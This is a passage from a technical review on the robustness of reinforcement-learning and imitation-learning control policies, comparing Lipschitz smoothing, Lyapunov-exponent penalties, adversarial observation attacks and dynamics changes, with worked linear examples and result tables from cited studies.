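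The guarantee weakens when the policy acts in discrete steps. In the example, the loop is stable as long as the product of k and the motor's strength is between 0.2 and 2.2. The sharp policy therefore withstands a motor that delivers between 17% and 183% of the command, while the smooth policy withstands one that delivers between 50% and 550%. The smooth policy copes better with a motor that is too strong but worse with one that is too weak.

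Real sensors rarely measure the full state. The standard remedy combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy readings, with a regulator that acts on the estimate. This combination, called LQG, is optimal when the noise is Gaussian, but Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

His counterexample has two state variables and one noisy reading. Let q be the weight of the state in the cost and s the strength of the random forces. The gains of the regulator and the filter are then

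$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+s}.$$

If the motor delivers m times the command, stability requires $1 + (1-m)\,df > 0$, so m must stay below $1 + 1/(df)$. With q = s = 100, a motor that is 0.7% too strong makes the system unstable. Reducing q and s lowers the gains and widens the margin, but f and d never fall below 4, so the upper margin is at most 1/16, or about 6%, for any controller in this family, however smooth.

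*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) uses the same example in discrete time. The optimal controller in this version is stable only if the motor delivers between 98.02% and 100.07% of the command, and its phase margin is 0.07 degrees. An agent that remembered past readings and learned this task perfectly would arrive at the same controller, so better training would not make it safer.

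Doyle suggested designing the filter for extra, fictitious noise. This gives up some optimality to regain robustness and, like later recovery methods, requires a model of the system. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) estimates gain and delay margins by experiment when no model exists. Doyle's example shows that robustness can depend on what the agent observes as well as on how smoothly it reacts. Because he built the example to be fragile, it doesn't show that most controllers that use estimated states are fragile.

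### When the policy produces its own evidence

Learned policies can show the same gap between a policy's sensitivity and that of its loop. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained simulated robot arms to copy human demonstrations after adding noise to the object's recorded position. The policies learned to discount the noisy reading because the arm's own position already indicated where the demonstrator was heading. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random start, kept about a quarter of their normal sensitivity when trained with 12 millimetres of noise on a task called Can.

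In use, however, the policy moves the arm, so the arm's position reflects the policy's earlier estimates. Malili added a constant 10-millimetre error to the reading and measured how far the gripper's aim shifted. In all 15 policies that passed the preset checks, the aim shifted more than expected from the action's sensitivity, and eight met the study's criterion for following the error fully.

Until the gripper touches the can, a constant error produces exactly the same readings as a displaced can. A policy that follows a displaced can must therefore follow the false reading too. Three of the policies that only partly followed the error also followed a real displacement only 60% to 81% of the way, so they appeared to resist the error only because they were slow to respond.

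On the Can task with perfect readings, diffusion policies trained without noise succeeded 100% of the time. Those trained with 24 millimetres of noise were the least sensitive and succeeded 22% of the time. Low sensitivity may not be the cause, because the amount of training noise predicted success equally well. The study also covers only imitation in simulation, with two training runs per setting.

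### Damping only the irrelevant inputs

In *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue from this difficulty against smoothing in general. A robot reaching for a pot should follow the pot and ignore the fruit beside it, but a penalty on total sensitivity weakens its response to both.

Their alternative, InneR, leaves the strength of the responses alone and makes their directions consistent. If moving a banana doesn't change the action in one state, it shouldn't change the action in similar states either. For a deterministic policy with n inputs and m action components, where n is larger than m, training proceeds as follows:

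1. Compute the policy Jacobian J at each state in a batch, and from it the matrix $A = J^\top J$. A small shift Δ of the input changes the action by a length of $\sqrt{\Delta^\top A \Delta}$. The shifts for which this is zero form the null space, the set of changes that the policy ignores.
2. For each state, find the seven others whose null spaces are most similar, and average the eight matrices.
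3. Add up the n − m smallest eigenvalues of the average. They are all zero if the eight states ignore the same n − m directions.
4. Divide by the sum of all the eigenvalues, and add the result to the training loss with a chosen weight.

Because of the division, the policy can't lower the penalty by shrinking all its responses. The grouping lets relevance change during a task. For example, a robot stacking two blocks can ignore the lower block until it has grasped the upper one.

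Christie and colleagues tested InneR on a real robot arm against ordinary imitation and a penalty on the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the Jacobian's singular values. For diffusion policies, the penalty used an analogous quantity. When the robot had to close a coffee maker, the norm penalty cut the response to the relevant object by 71% and the response to distractors by 69%, while InneR cut them by 6% and 19%. With three distractors in the observed state, average success over three tasks was 57% with InneR and 18% with ordinary imitation. Without distractors, it was 75% with InneR, 73% with ordinary imitation and 25% with the norm penalty.

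This supports the objection, though it doesn't show that damping always hurts. In reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues' penalty raised clean returns. Even in Christie and colleagues' tests, the norm penalty helped against sensor noise. With 1 millimetre of noise added to the object positions, the robot closed the coffee maker in five of ten trials with InneR, four of ten with the norm penalty and two of ten with neither. At 2 millimetres, both regularised policies failed.

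InneR does little against such noise, because an error in the relevant object's position lies in a direction to which the policy must stay sensitive. The system with one input and one action has no irrelevant direction to align. Any linear policy has an InneR penalty of zero, however sharp it is. InneR also made training 5 to 6.5 times slower in a test with 16 inputs.

### Penalising the growth of errors

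A more direct remedy is to penalise the loop's own sensitivity. Its usual measure is the maximal Lyapunov exponent,

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{\|\delta_0\|\to 0}\ \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\|\delta_t\|}{\|\delta_0\|},$$

where $\delta_t$ is the gap after t steps between two runs that start almost identically. A positive exponent means that small gaps grow. In the linear example λ is the logarithm of |1.2 − k|, which gives 0.18 without control, −0.22 for the smooth policy and minus infinity for the sharp one.

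*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) measured the exponent for three algorithms on seven simulated tasks. It was zero when the robots took no action but positive with trained policies on every walking, standing and running task, so the policies had created the instability. On one task, runs whose initial torso angles differed by less than a thousandth of a degree drifted apart after 50 steps and earned different returns.

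This weakens the premise that small changes in action reduce return only slightly. Young and Pugeault cite a proof that the return is guaranteed to vary smoothly with the policy only if λ is below −ln γ, even when rewards and dynamics are smooth. For γ = 0.99 the limit is about 0.01, and λ for their walking policies was roughly ten times that.

To reduce the exponent, Young and Pugeault modified Dreamer V3, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on imagined runs. They added a penalty equal to the variance among three imagined runs from the same state. The penalty doesn't include sensor error, and the policy can also lower it by acting less randomly, so a lower penalty doesn't necessarily mean a more stable loop. The table shows the effect on the six tasks that they later tested with Gaussian observation noise.

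| Task | Exponent | Clean return | Under observation noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.169 → 0.065 | 973 → 962 | Similar |
| Walker Walk | 0.161 → 0.141 | 949 → 951 | Better |
| Walker Run | 0.135 → 0.111 | 646 → 698 | Better |
| Cheetah Run | 0.034 → 0.028 | 738 → 675 | Similar |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.025 → 0.023 | 979 → 971 | Better |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.015 → 0.024 | 781 → 866 | Better |

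The penalty helped on four tasks, but the changes in the exponent don't explain which ones. The exponent fell most on Walker Stand, where the penalty helped little under noise, and rose on Cartpole Swingup, where the penalty did help.

Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, trace the instability to rewards that leave part of the state unconstrained. A reward for walking may depend only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the legs don't have to follow a regular path. GIFT takes a trained policy, records 128 runs and keeps the one with the highest return. It then trains the policy further on a new reward, which is highest when each observation matches the next point of the recorded run. With SAC on a walking humanoid, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.003 and the return rose from 920 to 940.

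The results with PPO were mixed. The exponent rose slightly on Walker Walk, and on the humanoid tasks the original policies had hardly learned anything. Young and Pugeault tested GIFT with small changes to the starting state but not with continuing sensor noise or attacks, so its effect on robustness to either is unknown. *Stable-BC* (2024) applies a related idea to imitation by training the policy so that departures from the demonstrated states shrink.

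The exponent measures how quickly an error fades but not how large the error was when it entered. The sharp linear policy has the best possible exponent, yet it lets through nearly twice as much random sensor noise as the smooth one.

### Can local smoothing escape the trade-off?

Defenders of smoothness can reply that these objections apply mainly to uniform smoothing. *L2C2* (Kobayashi, 2022) penalises changes of action only within a small region around each visited state, and the region's size depends on the distance to the next state. The weight of the penalty is constant, but the ordinary training loss outweighs it where the task needs a sharp response. In four simulated tasks with white noise, L2C2 performed as well as or better than earlier methods.

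The unstable linear system allows a test of the idea. Suppose a policy reacts with slope 0.4 to readings of size up to 2, and with slope 1.2 to whatever exceeds 2. Under a constant force of 1, the system settles where the action balances the force and the system's own growth:

$$0.4 \times 2 + 1.2\,(x-2) = 0.2x + 1, \qquad x = 2.6.$$

The smooth policy let the same force push x to 5.0. With local smoothing, the spread under random sensor noise is about 0.7, almost as low as with the smooth policy. Local smoothing avoids the worst failure and keeps most of the benefit. However, the worst-case sensor error still pushes x to 2.0, because the readings stay within the range where the policy responds gently. With a delay of one step, small deviations die out, but a large enough push starts the same growing oscillation as under the sharp policy.

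Training with L2C2 would not necessarily produce this mixed policy. The regions it smooths over shrink as the steps get smaller, so without noise in training it would smooth least near the target, where the mixed policy is gentlest.

No policy that sees only the current reading can avoid the trade-off entirely. It receives the sum x + n, so it must react the same way to a sensor error as to a real displacement of the same size. A policy with memory could compare successive readings to tell them apart, but that requires estimating the state, which removed the guaranteed margins in Doyle's example.

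## From random noise to worst-case observation errors

Random sensor noise is easy to add to a test, but a policy that performs well under it may still be vulnerable to worst-case errors. One reason is that, in the earlier linear example of the feedback loop, the gain that suited random noise (0.37) was far from the best gain against a worst-case error (1.2). Another reason is the number of inputs.

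### What the number of inputs does

Suppose that a policy with d inputs responds to a small error e in its reading by changing its output by g · e, where g is the gradient. The worst error of length r points along g and changes the output by ‖g‖r. A random error of the same length has no preferred direction, so on average each of d perpendicular axes carries an equal share, r²/d, of its squared length. Let one of the axes lie along g. The mean squared change of the output is then ‖g‖²r²/d, and

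$$\frac{\text{worst-case change}}{\text{typical random change}} = \frac{\|g\|\,r}{\|g\|\,r/\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}.$$

This explains the factor of 84 for an 84-by-84-pixel image. Tolerance of noise therefore carries over to attacks, but only to smaller ones. If random errors of length r are harmless, then by this argument worst-case errors are guaranteed to be harmless only up to length r/√d.

The gap between the effects of random and worst-case errors can be smaller when the policy has several outputs, because a random error can then change the output in more directions. With d readings and m outputs, the factor lies between √(d/m) and √d. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 111 readings and 8 motors, it lies between 3.7 and 10.5.

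Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved a similar result for image classifiers in *Robustness of Classifiers* (2016). Where the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, a random error that changes the label must be about √d times as long as the smallest worst-case error that does. Their proof assumes low curvature, just as the calculation above assumes a policy that is close to linear over the length of the error.

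A similar loss occurs when the guarantee and the disturbance are measured in different norms. A sensor's specification usually limits the error of each reading separately. If each of d readings can be off by ε, the total error can have an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so for a policy with an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L, the guarantee only limits the change in output to Lε√d. For the image, √d is 84, so this bound is 84 times as large as the bound for an error of total length ε. The true worst case is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. For the pendulum policy $u = -8y - 6\omega$, this is 14ε, while the guarantee gives 17.3ε, since L = 10 and d = 3.

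Most of the experiments below limit the error in each reading separately and draw random errors uniformly within the same limits. The worst error then changes a single output of the policy between √3 and √(3d) times as much as a typical random error, where d is the number of readings. The upper end is 5.7 for Hopper, which has 11 readings, 7.1 for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which have 17, and 18 for Ant. These factors apply to one action, and the return a policy loses also depends on the effects of its errors over time.

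### A decision process with a false sensor

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced SA-Reg, modeled attacks on observations as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The adversarial version adds a function h that replaces the true state s with a false reading h(s) from a permitted set B(s) around s. The policy acts on h(s), but the reward and the next state depend on the true state and the action.

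If the policy stays fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. It observes the true state, its action is the false observation it gives the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Researchers can therefore train the adversary with the same algorithms that train the agent.

SA-Reg tries to keep the attacked policy close to the undisturbed one. At each visited state it penalises

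$$\max_{\tilde s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\big),$$

where the total variation $D_{TV}$ is half the L1 distance between two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the easier Kullback–Leibler divergence takes its place.

Finding the exact maximum is hard. SR²L's gradient search may miss the worst shift and so underestimate the policy's sensitivity. SA-Reg can use convex relaxation, which propagates the whole range of permitted readings through the network to compute limits that the output cannot exceed. This method may overestimate the policy's sensitivity.

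### A correct bound that rarely applies

The justification for SA-Reg is a bound on the return that an attack can take away. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected it to

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{wc}) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{TV}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{wc})[s]\big].$$

Here $\pi^{wc}$ is the policy under the worst attack, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and the average is over the states that the undisturbed policy visits. The coefficient is the sum of $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which accounts for the different immediate rewards that changed actions earn, and $2\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which accounts for the different states they lead to.

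Zhang and colleagues had left out a factor of 1/(1−γ) in the first contribution. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the correction raises the coefficient from 19,802 to 20,000, which hardly matters in practice. More usefully, the new bound replaces the maximum total variation over all states with the average, which is what training penalises. The new bound is also half that of Bukharin and colleagues.

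The new bound has the same weakness as theirs. With these values, no attack can cause a loss of more than 200, so the bound is informative only if the average total variation stays below 0.01. For a policy that draws its action from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation, this means the errors must shift the mean action by less than about a fortieth of that standard deviation. Like theirs, the bound is useless for deterministic policies with continuous actions.

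A better proof could not lower the coefficient for all tasks, because in some tasks the agent can't recover from a mistake. Suppose an agent earns 1 at each step for the right action, but one wrong action traps it, so that step and every later one earn −1. If an attack makes one action in 10,000 wrong, the agent loses 1.98 on average, and the bound is 2. If it makes one action in 100 wrong, the agent loses about 100, and the bound is 200. Most robots can recover from a bad step, but total variation doesn't measure whether they can.

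*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* covers deterministic policies by assuming that rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with both state and action, which is again untrue of the simulated robots in its tests. It also tests a stochastic policy on CartPole, where a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. With the Lipschitz constant and error size from that test, the theorem gives an upper bound of 2 on the total variation, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

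Andam and colleagues derive similar bounds for two other regularisers. Radial trains the policy on its loss under worst-case action probabilities, and WocaR-RL favours actions whose value stays high under attack. Each bound also contains the SA-Reg penalty, and they argue that this is why adding SA-Reg helps both methods. The argument is somewhat convincing for Radial. In the WocaR-RL bound, however, the term specific to WocaR-RL is the negative of the lost return. The inequality is therefore the SA-Reg bound doubled, with the lost return subtracted from both sides. It gives no independent reason to combine WocaR-RL with SA-Reg, so the case for doing so rests on experiments.

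### Noise and attack side by side

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, tested policies under random and worst-case errors, with the same limit on the error in each reading. Each cell below gives the mean return without disturbance, then under uniform random errors, then under the most harmful of seven attacks. VALT-SOFT is one of their own methods.

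| Task | PPO | SAC | SAC with SA-Reg | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,018 / 3,122 / 871 | 3,199 / 3,213 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 3,234 / 2,947 | 3,228 / 3,230 / 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 3,895 / 3,953 / 540 | 5,866 / 5,601 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,824 / 5,180 | 5,604 / 5,609 / 4,981 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,917 / 5,674 / −128 | 10,985 / 6,411 / −51 | 6,350 / 6,127 / 2,026 | 5,881 / 5,798 / 3,584 |
| Ant | 5,628 / 5,586 / −404 | 6,583 / 996 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 6,117 / 68 | 6,719 / 6,552 / 2,757 |

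PPO would have passed a test with random noise on all four robots, losing at most 4% of its return. Under the attacks, it lost at least 70% of its return on every robot and all of it on two.

SAC, which rewards entropy, kept 93% of its return under the attacks on Hopper. Nakanishi and colleagues describe the SAC methods, including plain SAC, as strongly robust on Walker2d as well, but one attack there reduced plain SAC's return from 5,866 to 337. On Ant, even random noise eliminated most of its return. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that entropy might help because false readings look to the agent like altered dynamics, which the theorem of Eysenbach and Levine covers. But the rewards still depend on the true states, so they no longer match the agent's readings, and the theorem also excludes deterministic simulators. The Hopper result does not prove that entropy was responsible, because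 SAC and PPO differ in many other ways.

With SA-Reg, SAC became robust on Walker2d with almost no loss of clean return. On HalfCheetah, the clean return fell by 42%, attacks reduced the remainder by two thirds, and plain SAC scored slightly higher under random noise. On Ant, the penalty raised the return under random noise from 996 to 6,117, but the return under the worst attack was only 68. A smoothness penalty aimed at attacks can therefore make a policy tolerate random noise without giving it useful protection against those attacks.

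Part of the reason may be that smoothing a policy does not change its plan. Nakanishi and colleagues compare a short, narrow bridge, which is the better choice in clear weather, with a longer, wide one, which is safer in fog. A smooth policy swerves less when it misjudges its position, but it may still take the narrow bridge. SA-Reg also penalises a harmless change of action as much as one that ends in a fall.

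Their method, VALT, trains the agent with errors that it weights by the damage they do. The probability of each false reading $\tilde s$ is

$$\nu(\tilde s \mid s) \propto p(\tilde s \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(-V(s,\tilde s)/\alpha\big),$$

where p is uniform over the permitted readings and V(s, s̃) is the value, including an entropy bonus, that the agent can expect if it is in state s but acts on s̃. A very large α gives random noise, and an α close to zero gives the worst-case error. The agent's own value estimates supply V, so there is no need to train a separate adversary in the environment.

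VALT-SOFT, which combines this formula with SA-Reg, kept 61% of its return on HalfCheetah and 41% on Ant, compared with 32% and 1% for SA-Reg alone. A variant that mixes random errors with the worst one it finds scored higher on HalfCheetah (4,647) but lower on Ant (1,487). The agent trained against attacks, so its robustness is not incidental, but the improvement over SA-Reg alone suggests how much protection smoothness fails to provide on the harder tasks. The figures come from each method's median training run and only twenty episodes per test, so small differences between methods mean little.

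#### Policies that imitate an expert

Policies trained without a reward show the same difference between noise and attack. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* trains networks to copy an expert's actions. Each layer has an adjustable limit on how much it can enlarge an error, and training adds a penalty when the product of these limits exceeds a chosen Lipschitz constant. The cells again give the return without disturbance, under random noise and in the worst case.

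| Task | No regulariser | SR²L | Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,378 / 4,370 / 1,394 | 4,418 / 4,347 / 1,379 | 4,370 / 4,368 / 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5,399 / 5,244 / 2,348 | 5,449 / 5,380 / 2,430 | 5,313 / 5,313 / 3,548 |
| Hopper | 3,340 / 2,087 / 889 | 3,182 / 1,507 / 873 | 3,330 / 2,647 / 1,094 |
| CartPole | 483 / 480 / 186 | 440 / 400 / 177 | 473 / 474 / 207 |

On Walker2d, random noise reduced the unregularised policy's return by 0.2%, while the worst attack reduced it by 68%. The Lipschitz penalty made no visible difference under noise, where there was almost no loss to recover, but it raised the worst-case return by 63%. On Humanoid, the penalty raised the worst-case return by 51%. The gains on Hopper and CartPole were small, and on Hopper the standard deviation across episodes was about 500, more than twice the gain.

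SR²L barely changed the worst-case returns, although it had slowed the loss of return under attack in Shen and colleagues' reinforcement learning tests. One possible reason is that the SR²L penalty applies only near states the expert visited, so it may not help once an attack has driven the robot elsewhere.

#### Thousands of attackers

Andam and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They trained PPO policies with different regularisers on three robots and tested each method on each robot against 2,328 learned attackers. The attackers came from three families and differed in their training settings. The computation took about 33,000 processor-hours. The table gives the clean return and the lowest return across the three families. "Adaptive" means that training raises the penalty's weight when the estimated loss under attack exceeds a tolerated share of the return, and lowers it otherwise.

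| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| SA-Reg, adaptive | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| Radial with SA-Reg | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| Radial with SA-Reg, adaptive | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
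| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |

Adding SA-Reg to Radial or WocaR-RL raised the worst return on every robot, by more than 3,400 points on Walker2d. This is good evidence that low sensitivity to the input helps against attacks as well as noise. Used alone, however, SA-Reg kept 77% of the return on HalfCheetah, 32% on Hopper and 7% on Walker2d.

The failure on Walker2d may be due more to the weight of the penalty than to smoothness itself. With an adaptive weight, almost the same penalty kept 67%. Andam and colleagues chose among trained agents first by clean return, which may have favoured agents with a weak penalty. But more pressure towards robustness did not always help. When they lowered the tolerated loss from 20% to 10%, the adaptive Radial method's return on HalfCheetah under one family of attacks fell from 4,680 to 888.

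On Hopper, no method kept more than 57%, although plain SAC kept 93% in tests by Nakanishi and colleagues with the same limit on the errors. The SAC tests used fewer attackers, which may explain part of the difference. But PPO with SA-Reg kept only 42% in those same tests, so the learning algorithm seems to matter too. The table shows the most robust agent found for each method, so it is a better guide to what a method can achieve than to what a typical training run produces. It has no row for PPO without a regulariser.

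### How strong were the attacks?

Attacks can reveal that a policy is fragile, but a policy that withstands them may still be unsafe, because a better attacker might do more harm. Reviewers of the original SA-Reg paper complained that its adversaries were weak. Nakanishi and colleagues also note that the paper had no practical attacker that aimed to reduce long-term return, and that its policies proved less robust against stronger attacks developed later.

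The smooth policy from the linear example shows how much an attacker can gain by planning ahead. A constant sensor error of size 1 pushes the system to a distance of 2.0 from the target. If the error changes sign at every step, its effects mostly cancel and the distance settles at 0.22. Both patterns change the action by the same amount at each step, so an attacker that only maximises this change could choose either, even though the constant error pushes the system about nine times as far from the target.

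Learned attackers can plan, but their training may fail. In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, a policy trained using PPO with SA-Reg scored 4,323 on Walker2d without disturbance. An attacker trained with PPO reduced the score only to 4,101, so testing with it alone would have made the policy look almost invulnerable. An attacker with the same design and the same limit on observation errors, but trained with SAC, reduced the score to 293.

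No single attack was the most harmful in every case. On Walker2d, an attack that relied on estimated values had no effect on the unregularised imitator, leaving its return at 4,377, while an attack on the policy's actions reduced it to 1,394. On Ant, a simple search that used the agent's own value estimates harmed one version of VALT more than any learned attacker did.

#### When the gradient misleads

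Many attacks search for harmful errors by following the network's gradient. They fail if the gradient carries no useful information, even when harmful errors exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose the pendulum policy rounded its reading of y to the nearest 0.1 before multiplying it by −8. Its torque would then change in steps as y changed. The gradient would be zero on each step, giving an attacker no direction to follow, but near an edge an error of 0.001 could change the torque by 0.8. Any measurement that used only gradients would rate this policy as perfectly smooth.

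Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained the same six-layer network in two ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In supervised training, the network was given the right label for each image. In reinforcement learning, it chose a label, received a reward of 1 if it was right, and explored by picking a random label half the time. The table shows the percentage of images each network classified correctly.

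| Test | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Standard gradient attack | 5.0 | 55.8 |
| Adaptive gradient attack | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| Search without gradients | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| Errors computed on the supervised network | 5.8 | 8.3 |

The size of the errors may differ from one row to the next, so only comparisons within a row are safe. Under the standard attack, reinforcement learning appears to make a classifier eleven times as accurate, but under the search without gradients, the advantage is less than half a percentage point. In the last row, errors computed on a different network did far more harm to the reinforcement learning classifier than a direct attack with full access to its weights, which shows that the standard attack missed harmful errors.

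Measurements of the gradient show why. During the standard attack, successive gradients of the supervised network pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. For the reinforcement learning network it was about −0.2, so successive steps partly undid each other. Before the attack, however, the average gradient of the reinforcement learning network's loss was only 10% smaller than that of the supervised network, so its apparent robustness did not come with a comparable gain in smoothness.

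Reinforcement learning did seem to help when Zou and colleagues combined it with training on attacked images. Under the search without gradients, accuracy was 32.4%, compared with 19.6% for a supervised network also trained on attacked images. Under errors computed on the ordinary supervised network, the two accuracies were 30.9% and 9.5%. Masking can't easily explain these gains, but the amount of training might, since reinforcement learning made 2,000 passes through the data and supervised learning made 100.

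A classifier makes one decision per image and has no feedback loop, so these results don't show that control policies mask their gradients, but they do give reason to recheck some of the earlier tests. Shen and colleagues attacked their policies with the same gradient search they had used in training, so the policies may have become smoother or only harder to search. Results under learned attackers are less open to this doubt, because an attacker trained by reinforcement learning can work from the agent's returns alone. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound, such as those of Barbara and colleagues, avoid the problem for individual actions, because the bound also covers errors that no attacker has found.

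## From observation errors to forces, altered physics and delay

A Lipschitz bound limits how much wrong sensor readings can change a policy's action, but a push, a heavier load or a slippery floor leaves the readings correct and changes what the action does. The policy may then respond to its input as designed and still choose a bad action.

### What a bound on sensitivity leaves out

In the standard pendulum task, gravity acts on a leaning rod like a torque of 5y newton metres, where y is the sine of the angle. When gravity rises from 10 to 12, this torque becomes 6y. The familiar policy $u = -8y - 6\omega$ still produces enough torque to keep the rod upright. A smoother policy, $u = -5.5y - \omega$, has a Lipschitz constant of 5.6 instead of 10 and holds the rod upright at normal gravity, but at gravity 12 its torque is too weak and the rod falls. The observations contain no errors, so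 the smoothness bound correctly predicts that the policy's action in each state stays the same, but stronger gravity requires more torque.

More generally, let a*(s) be the right action in state s under the training physics and ã*(s) the right action under the altered physics. Then

$$\|\pi(s) - \tilde a^*(s)\| \le \|\pi(s) - a^*(s)\| + \|a^*(s) - \tilde a^*(s)\|.$$

The first term depends on how well the policy learned its task, the second depends on how much the environment has changed, and neither includes the policy's Lipschitz constant.

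A proof by Zhao, Zuo and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Regularized Policy Learning Guided by Trajectory Optimization*, allows a closer comparison. It covers deterministic policies in smooth, deterministic environments and measures performance as a cost, so lower is better. If every reading is off by at most ζ, the total discounted cost rises by at most

$$\frac{L_\pi\,(c_u + \gamma L_J f_u)}{1-\gamma}\,\zeta.$$

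Here $L_\pi$ is the policy's Lipschitz constant, $c_u$ and $f_u$ limit how strongly the immediate cost and the next state respond to the action, and $L_J$ limits how strongly the total cost depends on the starting state. Now let the error strike the next state itself, as a push does. The same argument gives

$$\frac{\gamma L_J}{1-\gamma}\,\zeta,$$

and the factor $L_\pi$ is gone. The policy still matters through $L_J$, which depends on how far the loop stretches the gap between two runs in one step. In the earlier linear example, that factor is 0 for the sharp policy and 0.8 for the smooth one. If the cost is the distance from the target, smoothing therefore makes the bound against pushes nearly five times as large when γ = 0.99.

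Smoothness protects better against delay, because the bound for observation errors also applies to a late reading. For a policy without memory, a late action has the same effect, since in both cases the motor applies the action meant for an earlier state. If the readings change at a rate of at most v and the delay is τ, the action is off by at most Lvτ.

The errors from delay can be large, though. At 50 decisions per second, a leg joint turning at 10 radians per second moves 0.2 radians in one step, forty times the 0.005 shift Zhao and colleagues used in training. Even if the error in each action is limited, the loop can become unstable, as it did with the smooth linear policy when the delay reached three steps.

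### A robot arm with lighter links

Zhao and colleagues' method, VERONICA, trains a policy by imitation. An optimiser uses a model of the robot to compute good trajectories, and a network learns to copy them. Training adds a penalty much like that of Shen and colleagues. A second version, VERONICA-SAR, also accounts for how the worst-case shift depends on the network's weights, as ERNIE does.

The comparison policy trained with random Gaussian shifts instead. All three policies controlled a simulated three-joint arm in 100 reaching tasks. The table shows the average distance between the end of the arm and its goal, in centimetres.

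| Test | Gaussian shifts | VERONICA | VERONICA-SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 16.2 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Noise in the readings | 17.5 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Noise in the next state | 17.3 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Each link 0.25 kg lighter | 21.4 | 5.2 | 12.3 |

Both versions of VERONICA were more accurate than the Gaussian policy in every test, but they were already far more accurate without any disturbance. Noise in the readings added 0.8 and 0.2 centimetres to their errors, compared with 1.3 for the Gaussian policy, as the smoothness argument predicts. Noise in the next state increased the smoothed policies' errors more, by 2.4 and 1.4 centimetres, compared with 1.1 for the Gaussian policy.

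The oddest result came from the lighter arm, which nearly doubled the error of VERONICA-SAR but slightly reduced that of plain VERONICA. Both penalties target the same sensitivity, so smoothness alone is unlikely to explain the difference, which may instead come from how each policy happened to fit the original arm.

Zhao and colleagues also tried VERONICA-SAR on a one-legged hopping robot, where the planning model differed from the simulator. The policy did better than replaying the planned actions without feedback. But the policy could use the robot's state to correct its mistakes, so this comparison shows the value of feedback more than that of smoothness.

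### Smoothing the critic instead of the policy

The bound against pushes contains $L_J$, the sensitivity of the total cost to the state, which suggests smoothing values instead of actions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, did this to the critic, the value network. They combined the smoothing with worst-case training in three steps:

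1. After each transition, search the neighbourhood of the next state, up to a distance ε in each reading, for the state with the lowest estimated value.
2. Use this value in place of the actual next state's value when judging the action, as if altered physics had led to the worse state.
3. When updating the critic, add a penalty on its gradient, $\lambda\|\nabla V\|_1^2$, so that its estimates change gently from state to state.

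The constant in the bound describes the true value function, but the penalty smooths only the critic's estimate of it. If the true function is steep, flattening the estimate doesn't make a push less harmful. Smoothing the critic can only help by leading training to a better policy, so its effect has to be measured.

Chen and colleagues trained PPO policies four times per setting and tested them on a grid of environments with mass and friction multiplied by factors from 0.2 to 1.8. The table gives the mean return without changes, then the lowest mean return among environments where the larger of the two changes was 48%, and the lowest where it was 80%. For the two methods with worst-case training, ε is 0.003.

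| Training | Ant | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6,340 / 4,993 / 4,005 | 498 / 470 / 223 |
| With worst-case values | 5,998 / 4,714 / 3,764 | 498 / 426 / 333 |
| With worst-case values and a smooth critic | 6,985 / 5,539 / 4,223 | 498 / 494 / 357 |

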